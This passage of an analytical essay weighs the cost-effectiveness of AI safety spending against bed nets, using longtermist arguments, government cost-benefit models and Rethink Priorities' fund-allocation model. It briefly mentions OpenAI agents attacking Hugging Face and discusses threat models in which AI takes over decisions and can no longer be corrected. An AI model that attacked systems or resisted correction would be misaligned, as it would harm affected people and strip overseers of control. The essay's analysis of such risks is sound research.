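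Defenders point to cases where training produced the wrong goal. In one game, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused.

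A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable agent with real tools would do, and Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is better evidence about harmful behaviour, although it came nowhere near disempowering humanity.

Thorstad's criticism could justify lowering the estimate of the risk, but not to zero. If a reader lowers it from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, $100 spent on research still saves one life in expectation when 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. Bed nets save more lives per dollar only if the reader also expects a much smaller future or much less effective research.

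### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always accepts such gambles when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider reliance on fanaticism one of the most plausible reasons their argument might fail.

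They reply that avoiding fanaticism has its own drawback, and cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Suppose someone who can save 1,000 lives for certain is offered a 99.9 per cent chance of saving vastly more, then a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more again, and so on. Each offer looks better than the last, but after enough of them the person is left with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives. Anyone who refuses to end up there, and ranks options consistently, must turn down at least one offer that lowers the chance only slightly, no matter how many more lives it could save.

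Greaves and MacAskill add that the chances may not be so tiny. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. That is about ten times the risk of dying on a 35-mile bike ride, and cyclists wear helmets for that. For a donor with $10,000, the chance is one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the worry about relying on tiny chances is more serious in that case.

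However, the size of the future is also uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10¹⁸ lives could come from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system. A donor who ignores chances that small has to use the 10¹⁴ lives of an Earthbound future instead, and Thorstad objects that humanity may be very unlikely to last long enough to reach even that number.

### Not knowing whether the work helps

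Cluelessness is the problem that we may be unable to tell whether an action will make the far future better or worse. A shopping trip can change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out in expectation, because we have no reason to expect more good ones than bad. AI safety work is harder to assess because people can give reasons on both sides. It might prevent a disaster, but it might also make a dangerous system look safe enough to release.

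Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 51 per cent chance of lowering existential risk by one in 100,000 and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, each $100 saves two lives on average. If the percentages are swapped, each $100 loses two lives on average. If a donor can say only that the chance of helping is between 45 and 55 per cent, the estimate ranges from ten lives saved to ten lost per $100. Under one common rule for vague probabilities, an option is better only if it is better across the whole range, so neither AI safety nor bed nets would count as better than the other.

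Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that safety research is as likely to do harm as good. They also doubt that any reasonable range of estimates would include a benefit as low as 0.001 lives per $100, though they find this less clear when probabilities are vague. But they acknowledge that people can be wrong about what matters. A longtermist in the Middle Ages, for example, might have overlooked science and supported spreading Christianity by force.

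If no current project is good enough, Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research into which projects would help, or investing the money for later generations to spend. That supports longtermism but not necessarily more AI safety grants today. Cluelessness about long-run effects doesn't automatically favour malaria nets either, because a child who survives malaria may have descendants for thousands of years, and their calculation leaves out what those descendants do.

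### How attitudes to risk change the ranking

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities tested how robust the case for existential risk work is. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes the results. Clatterbuck's colleague Laura Duffy counted only the next three generations and allowed for projects that do nothing or make matters worse. In one scenario, a project has a 20 per cent chance of having any effect, and if it does, a 55 per cent chance that the effect is good.

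Researchers typically estimate that an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is at the bottom of that range. Duffy found that projects removing less than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion were roughly as cost-effective as malaria nets, while those removing much more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective. Even under her most favourable assumptions, existential risk projects were only about 100 times as cost-effective as nets. If one accepts Rethink Priorities' moral weights for animals, campaigns for cage-free hens were at least as cost-effective as existential risk work in every plausible scenario.

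Another colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, modelled the value of the long-run future under different paths for existential risk and different rates at which the value of each period might grow. The future was 110 million times as valuable under a time of perils followed by rapid growth as it was under constant risk with no growth. The group's 2026 model for dividing a fund, discussed later, also requires scoring the far future.

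Rethink Priorities then replaced expected value with several formal rules for people who dislike risk. Some favoured existential risk work more strongly than expected value does, and others favoured global health. The results differ because people may fear different things. Even if two donors agree on every probability, one who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes for the world has more reason to fund protection against an AI catastrophe, while one who mainly fears that their own gift will achieve nothing has more reason to buy bed nets.

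## Cost-benefit analysis for governments

Governments already spend money on reducing small risks of death, such as those from car crashes and dirty air, and they use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have applied this analysis to a package of measures against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war. The economist Charles Jones has used it to ask what share of national income should go to AI risk alone. Both analyses rely on benefits to people alive today. A democratic government would struggle to set its budget by the lives of people who may exist in a million years, since many voters don't think it matters whether those people ever exist.

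### The value of a statistical life

If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. This figure is a price for small reductions in risk for many people, and nobody uses it to decide how much to spend on rescuing a particular person, such as a trapped miner.

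Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing their choices, such as whether they buy bike helmets and smoke alarms or accept dangerous jobs, like flying new planes, for higher wages. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

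An agency multiplies this figure by the number of lives it expects a measure to save. Crash barriers that cost $50 million would pass if they saved eight lives, a benefit of $94 million, but fail if they saved four, a benefit of $47 million. The agency also discounts benefits that arrive later. At 7 per cent a year, the highest rate that American regulators use, a $1 benefit in ten years counts as 51 cents today. Presidents since Reagan have required this kind of analysis for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that took too little account of the results.

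### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one this decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

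They then cost a package of measures for ten years.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic protection from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
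| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
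3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent reduces it to $646 billion.

The package therefore returns $1.60 for every dollar. About 80 per cent of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive, and that part alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley chose deliberately cautious inputs. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. If one also uses the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate, the package returns over $20 per dollar.

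Health services often use a stricter test, a maximum price for a year of healthy life. At $100,000 per healthy year, the cautious version of the package is worth $412 billion and barely passes. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, it is worth half that and fails, although Shulman and Thornley believe many individual measures would still pass.

The 17 per cent barely affects the result, because it only limits how much risk there is to remove. The result depends on the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that match what we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000 of those worlds. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the cautious version fails if the true figure is one in 1,700.

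They also give no separate result for AI, which accounts for only 3 per cent of the itemised cost, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing. The pandemic measures pass even without counting the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

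On the same cautious inputs, the package's $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it alone lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which is more than six times as much per dollar, though their estimate covers risk over a century. But Shulman and Thornley wrote when the world spent less than $100 million a year on AI risk. Donors now expect to give nearly twice as much in 2026 as the package would provide in an average year, so a government that added $10 billion today would find fewer cheap opportunities.

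### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think it would make bad government policy. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny cut in the risk is worth almost any sacrifice today. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these projects, and most citizens would stop supporting it. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so it rarely justifies spending much more than that.

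They also expect that this limit would do little harm to future generations, because the best measures for preventing extinction already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test, and further measures partly duplicate them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

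The two approaches rank dangers differently. Ord thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1 per cent chance that nuclear war will permanently destroy humanity's prospects. He puts the chance that AI will do so at 10 per cent. AI is therefore a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war if you count only existential catastrophes, but only about twice as dangerous if you count the chance of billions of deaths. So a government that values present lives should give preventing nuclear war a higher priority than a longtermist would.

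Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund these only as much as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for others. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. In their view, longtermists may try to persuade the public to pay more, but should not lobby officials, even in private, to go beyond what the public wants, because that would give other citizens good reason to distrust them.

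The policy is somewhat more democratic than a longtermist one because it is based on how much people will pay to avoid a known danger. But the estimate of the danger's size comes from Ord and other specialists. A voter who thinks an AI catastrophe is science fiction wouldn't pay anything to prevent one, and studies of wages can't show what that voter would accept if they came to share Ord's beliefs.

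### From a 1 per cent risk to 5 per cent of income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with a simple calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger arrives within the next two decades, it could be worth spending roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year to avoid it.

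Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent.

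In conference slides titled *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calls the paper "admirably bold" but doubts its comparison with Covid. He argues that Covid killed identifiable people and the cost of responding was clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what the spending would achieve. He suggests also comparing AI risk with climate change, whose trends are more predictable and whose disasters are more concrete. He puts the share of US spending on preventing or limiting climate change at only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent.

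He also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from people who take small risks with their own lives in a world that will carry on without them. They might pay much more to prevent the end of everyone they know, and we can't learn from wage data how much more.

### How Jones finds the best amount

The napkin calculation estimates the value of removing the risk entirely, which differs from the best amount to spend when spending removes only part of the risk. A householder who would pay $1,000 never to be burgled should buy a $300 lock that halves the risk, because that reduction is worth $500 to her. A second $300 lock that removes another tenth of the original risk is worth only $100, so she should stop at one lock and spend $300 in total.

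To find where a society should stop, Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income *y* between consumption, *c*, and safety, *x*. The danger comes once, after ten years in the baseline case. The benefit of consumption is

> u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

With θ set at 2, this becomes ū − 1/c, where the constant ū represents the value of being alive at all. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds half a unit of wellbeing, and doubling it again adds only a quarter. People who are already comfortable therefore gain more from staying alive than from buying more things.

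Spending lowers the risk, δ, according to

> δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and αN measures how effective the spending is when N people each spend *x*. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and half of it is removable. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, which lowers the total to 0.75 per cent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625 per cent.

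The person should keep spending until

> u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, multiplied by V, the value of the rest of the person's life, which β discounts because it lies in the future. This is the rule about the last dollar, but it compares safety spending with consumption instead of with a rival cause.

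Jones also rearranges the condition so that safety spending, as a fraction of consumption, equals the percentage fall in risk from a 1 per cent increase in spending, multiplied by the risk itself and by the value of a life in years of consumption. Using values he considers low, he gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 per cent. Lashkari questions the 0.01, which is not based on data.

Solving the full model gives much larger answers.

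| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
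| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some concern for future generations | 29.5% |

The best budget is smaller if safety work is either less or more effective than in the baseline, because work that achieves little isn't worth the money and highly effective work needs less funding.

The last row adds modest altruism. Jones assumes that people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Each of those lives counts as worth twice the remaining life of a middle-aged American, because a newborn has longer to live. This triples the value of surviving and nearly doubles the best budget.

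Jones then ran 10 million simulations. In each, he drew the risk at random from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the other uncertain inputs from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in 33 per cent. With the same modest altruism, the average rose to 18.4 per cent of GDP, and the share of runs in which optimal spending was zero fell to 15 per cent.

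Optimal spending is zero when even the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Jones gives a rough test for this, which is to multiply the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years until the danger, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, optimal spending is zero. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Cutting either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its baseline value lowers the product to 0.6, and cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent lowers it to 0.3.

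### Ten years of costs

Jones prints every equation and baseline value, and rerunning the model reproduces his table. But the baseline answer fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000, about a quarter of what it costs. Jones also values eliminating all the removable risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP, yet he recommends spending 158 per cent of a year's GDP to eliminate two-thirds of it.

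The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption. He counts ten years of benefits from annual safety spending, but only one year of the consumption lost to it. If we count all ten years of lost consumption and change nothing else, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, and it stays at zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. In the modest altruism case, optimal spending is 2.7 per cent of GDP instead of 29.5 per cent.

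This doesn't show that governments should spend nothing, because the baseline also rests on a very pessimistic assumption about what the first dollars achieve. If spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, the first $1 billion lowers it by about one in 8 million. The American lives this saves are worth about $400 million, less than half the cost. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the reduction from $1 billion is 80 times as high, which makes the first billion worth $33 billion to Americans alone. If we put their estimate into the corrected model and let returns fall as Jones assumes, the best budget is about 0.6 per cent of GDP, or $175 billion a year.

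That is closer to what Jones says when he is being cautious. In slides from August 2025, he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, about $100 billion a year. Even this is more than 50 times what the donors tracked by Manifund expect to give in 2026. In a profile of his work for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), he said he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

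### Paying to be rid of the risk altogether

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach even larger numbers in *The Economics of p(doom)* by asking a different question. They imagine a benevolent planner, choosing on humanity's behalf, who compares a future in which AI takes over the economy safely and makes everyone rich with one in which it might kill everyone. They ask how much of its consumption humanity would give up, every year forever, to be certain of the safe future.

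Growiec and Prettner consider a case with a 1 per cent chance of extinction as soon as AI takes over, and a further 1 per cent chance that an initially well-behaved AI can't be corrected later and causes extinction after 50 years. Across 20 combinations of economic growth and discount rate, the planner always pays at least 10 per cent of consumption to remove these risks. With growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, it pays 25 per cent. To remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, it pays 87.5 per cent.

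Part of this payment protects wealth that doesn't exist yet. These figures assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are, so decades of 30 per cent growth are worth a great deal. The same formula gives a payment of about 19 per cent to remove a 1 per cent risk of immediate extinction. If growth stays at 1.75 per cent, the rate expected without an AI takeover, the payment falls to about 11 per cent.

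Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. That may be right, but their calculation can't show how much more it should invest, because it assumes that the payment works perfectly. The planner's 25 per cent, like the householder's $1,000 for never being burgled, is a payment for a guarantee. No one offers a guarantee that AI will be safe, and the 25 per cent doesn't measure what a real laboratory would achieve with the money.

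A society could also avoid the risk by not building the technology. With what Growiec and Prettner consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would only build an AI that could take over if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 per cent. Jones's earlier model, summarised in his slides, gives a wider range of answers. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year, people with little aversion to risk would accept a one-third chance that it killed everyone, while more cautious people would accept 2 per cent or less. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even the cautious would accept about 25 per cent, because they consider dying from AI no worse than dying from cancer.

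Lashkari questions whether safety spending and the pace of AI development are separate choices, because many proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI is developed. A government that made companies delay a system until it passed safety tests might spend very little public money, yet the delay could cost society more than a large research programme. That cost would not appear in a count of grants or in safety research spending as a percentage of GDP.

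### Where the probabilities come from

No AI catastrophe has happened, so every probability in these models is a judgement. Ord's 10 per cent is the product of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20 per cent chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording of the question. He deliberately uses a lower baseline of 1 per cent.

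Growiec and Prettner collect recent estimates, mostly from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The estimates range from below 0.01 per cent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 per cent, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI researcher, says about 50 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says 10 to 25 per cent. A group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 0.38 per cent. On the prediction site Metaculus, the estimated chance of human extinction by 2100 was about 5 per cent in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

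The next table applies some of these probabilities to Jones's baseline, first using his condition as published and then counting all ten years of costs. It assumes that all the danger falls within the next ten years.

| Probability of catastrophe | Best spending as published | With ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% (LeCun) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 5% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 16% | 0 |
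| 5% (lower survey median) | 33% | 8% |
| 10% (Ord) | 40% | 16% |
| 50% (Hinton) | 55% | 33% |

The best level of spending also depends on when people expect the danger. Estimates of AI risk usually cover the rest of the century. If a 10 per cent risk is spread evenly up to 2100, the risk in the coming decade is about 1.4 per cent, and the best level of spending, counting ten years of costs, is again zero. Two people who agree on the total risk and on what safety research achieves can therefore disagree about this decade's budget because one expects the danger sooner.

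A probability in the middle of the range isn't necessarily well informed. Growiec and Prettner break the danger into four steps: AI becomes able to do all valuable work, it takes over the main decisions, its goals differ from ours at the start, or they start out right but later go wrong and can't be corrected. Somebody who knows nothing and assigns 50 per cent to each step gets about 19 per cent, made up of 12.5 per cent from goals that are wrong at the start and 6.25 per cent from goals that go wrong later. Somebody else could reach 20 per cent after years of study, and the planner would set the same budget in both cases.

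Surveys have problems too. Lashkari lists several biases, including overconfidence and sensitivity to question wording. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complains that many of the survey's questions take the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Metaculus forecasts may instead understate the risk, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival wouldn't be alive to lose points.

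Lashkari also suggests that people may dislike not knowing the odds, as well as the danger itself. A planner who felt this way might choose the policy that does best under the worst believable probability. The most alarmed experts would then have the most influence over the budget, and deciding whom to believe would matter more than any of the equations.

### A pass mark, not a ranking

A measure passes a cost-benefit test when its benefits exceed its costs. A government with a limited budget can't fund every measure that passes, so it has to know which ones pass by the most. Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley compares AI with a full list of alternatives.

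Shulman and Thornley claim that their package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules. Under their cautious assumptions, it would cost $2.2 million per American life saved, before discounting, while the Department of Transportation accepts costs of up to $11.8 million. But the package is almost entirely pandemic protection, so ranking AI safety against air quality or road design would require separate estimates of how many lives an extra billion dollars would save in each area.

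Comparing the package with malaria prevention is harder still, because Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only American lives and so leaves out the children in countries like Malawi whom bed nets would save. Worldwide, lowering the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if the reduction is 0.5 points. Bed nets save a life for about $4,000.

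Shulman and Thornley think there is a good case for counting benefits to foreigners, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. Doing so would strengthen the argument for AI safety, since a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. It would strengthen the argument for bed nets far more. If a life is valued at $10 million, their counted benefit would rise from nothing to $2,500 for every dollar spent, and it would stay that high even if the danger from AI were smaller than Ord believes. Thorstad similarly argues, in discussing longtermism, that doubts about the danger from AI make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

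## A model that splits a fund across causes

Rethink Priorities, which had already tested how attitudes to risk change the ranking of causes, has built a model that compares AI safety directly with options such as bed nets. On 20 May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses the model to divide them among eight existing funds. It also released Donor Compass, an online tool that lets anyone run the model with their own assumptions.

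Two of the eight funds work on global health: GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund. Three work on animal welfare. The other three are Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons policy fund and its AI fund. The AI fund is small. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, it raised $20 million in the nine months to September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. A poor score for this fund wouldn't show that AI safety work in general is poor value. Rethink Priorities chose funds partly because it had data on them and expected early users to be interested, and it hasn't yet assessed larger AI funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

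Most prioritisation research in effective altruism compares projects within each cause, after money has been divided between causes by rough judgement. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2 per cent of the movement's prioritisation effort in 2025 went into comparing projects across causes. The figure depends on what counts as prioritisation, and Rethink Priorities published it while asking donors to fund this kind of work. Even if the true share were 10 per cent, very few people would be working on the comparison that determines where the money goes.

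### From effects to a score

The model starts with thousands to millions of simulations of what each fund's next dollars might achieve. For health funds, it counts years of life saved, years of illness or disability averted, and doublings of one person's income for a year. For animal funds, it counts years of suffering averted in each species. For catastrophe funds, it counts the years of human life that preventing a disaster would save.

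A worldview then converts these effects into one score. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a walkthrough using data from 31 March 2026, gives the formula for a single kind of effect:

> score = moral weight × Σₜ (value in period t × discount factor for period t)

A fund's total score is the sum of all its effects over six periods, from the next five years to everything more than 500 years away.

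The walkthrough's first donor is risk-neutral, cares about people in the far future as well as the present, and gives animals no weight. This donor assigns a year of life a moral weight of 1, and the lives saved by GiveWell's fund score as follows.

| Period | Value | Discount factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 years | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5 to 10 years | 910 | 0.95 | 864.5 |
| 10 to 20 years | 325 | 0.85 | 276.25 |
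| 20 to 100 years | 65 | 0.70 | 45.5 |
| 100 to 500 years | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Over 500 years | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The products add up to about 12,892. Rethink Priorities prints 12,895, a negligible difference. The weights are 0.8 for averting a year of disability and 0.3 for doubling an income for a year. With those effects included, GiveWell's total is 20,024.

Sentinel Bio's total is 1.12 × 10³¹. Nearly all of it comes from the last period, in which a slightly lower risk of extinction saves about 10³² years of life on average. Even after the donor multiplies that figure by 0.10, biosecurity scores more than 10²⁶ times as high as GiveWell. If the donor has $10 million, they give all of it to Sentinel Bio.

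With $100 million, diminishing returns begin to matter. The walkthrough allocates $10 million at a time to the fund with the highest score, then lowers that fund's score because its best opportunities now have funding. Sentinel Bio ends up with $60 million and the nuclear fund with $40 million. The real fund uses the same procedure in steps of $2 million, for an assumed budget of $200 million. This is a practical version of the rule about the last dollar, since each step goes where the next dollar does the most good.

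The AI fund gets nothing in this example. Its score is 1.10 × 10³⁰, about a tenth of Sentinel Bio's, so biosecurity and nuclear policy would both have to lose about 90 per cent of their marginal value before the AI fund received any money.

### Why the AI fund scores so low

The walkthrough's second donor has the same values but distrusts the most optimistic outcomes. This donor counts the worst 97.5 per cent of outcomes in full. An outcome at a higher percentile *p* gets a weight of

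> weight = e^(−(ln 100 / 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

The model's weight is 1 per cent at the 99th percentile and zero from the 99.9th upward, and this one change reverses the ranking.

| Fund | Score for the risk-neutral donor | Score for the sceptical donor |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
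| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The sceptical donor gives all $10 million to GiveWell. GiveWell's score barely changes because its best outcomes are not much better than its typical ones, whereas nearly all the expected benefit of the catastrophe funds comes from a few extremely good outcomes.

A project can get a negative score even if it saves lives on average. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of saving a million lives and a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a million deaths. On average it saves 5,000 lives. The good outcome lies above the 99th percentile, so the sceptical donor ignores almost all of it but still counts the bad outcome in full. The project's score falls to about −5,000, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm and will probably do neither.

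The two columns also show why the AI fund does so badly. Removing the best outcomes lowers its score from 0.11 to −2.71 (in units of 10³¹), so those outcomes add about 2.8 to the average and all the others together subtract about 2.7. For biosecurity, the best outcomes add about 1.2 and the others subtract only 0.05. In the model, then, the best outcomes of AI safety grants add more than twice as much benefit as those of biosecurity grants, but the other outcomes do about 50 times as much harm.

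The AI fund's score is a small difference between two very large numbers. The score would be zero if the best outcomes were 4 per cent less valuable. If the harm were half as large, it would be about 1.4 and the fund would come first. The fund's ranking therefore depends mostly on how often Rethink Priorities expects safety work to backfire. The forum user Nick Laing noted in the discussion under *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* that people still argue about whether those working on AI risk have done more good than harm so far.

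### Combining worldviews that disagree

Many donors will be unsure which of these two attitudes to risk is right. In the walkthrough, a donor gives 80 per cent credence to the sceptical view and 20 per cent to the risk-neutral view. To turn those credences into grants, the donor needs an aggregation method, a rule for combining the rankings of several worldviews into one allocation.

A simple rule divides the money among worldviews in proportion to their credences and spends each share on what that worldview favours. The sceptical view's $8 million goes to GiveWell, and the risk-neutral view's $2 million goes to Sentinel Bio. The risk-neutral share stays at $2 million whether biosecurity is, on that view, twice as good as GiveWell or 10²⁶ times as good.

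Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a very different result. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is by a worldview's own standards. The rule averages each fund's scores across worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives the money to the fund with the highest average:

- Sentinel Bio: 0.2 × (1.12 × 10³¹) + 0.8 × (−5.18 × 10²⁹) = 1.8 × 10³⁰
- GiveWell: 0.2 × 20,024 + 0.8 × 19,796 = 19,842
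- Longview's AI fund: 0.2 × (1.10 × 10³⁰) + 0.8 × (−2.71 × 10³¹) = −2.1 × 10³¹

All $10 million goes to Sentinel Bio, although the donor is 80 per cent confident in a view on which the grant does harm. Rethink Priorities explains that scores around 10³¹ overwhelm the sceptical view's scores of around 10⁴. GiveWell's score under the sceptical view is about that small, but biosecurity's is also enormous, and negative. On these figures, biosecurity would lose to GiveWell if the donor's credence in the risk-neutral view fell below about 4.4 per cent. The AI fund's average is positive only if that credence is above 96 per cent, so under this rule almost any doubt about the best outcomes rules the fund out.

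The problem of units that arose with hens and bed nets can also affect this rule. If one worldview values averting a year of disability at 0.8 of a year of life and another values it at 0.2, switching the unit from the year of life to the year of disability makes the second worldview's scores count four times as much relative to the first's. Rethink Priorities changed its unit in a similar way between its launch post and its November page.

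Dividing the money in proportion to credence avoids that problem but can miss good compromises. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence and a different fund is best under each, but a third fund is 90 per cent as good as the best one under both. Splitting the $10 million equally between the two best funds does $5 million worth of good by each worldview's standards, while putting it all into the third fund does $9 million worth.

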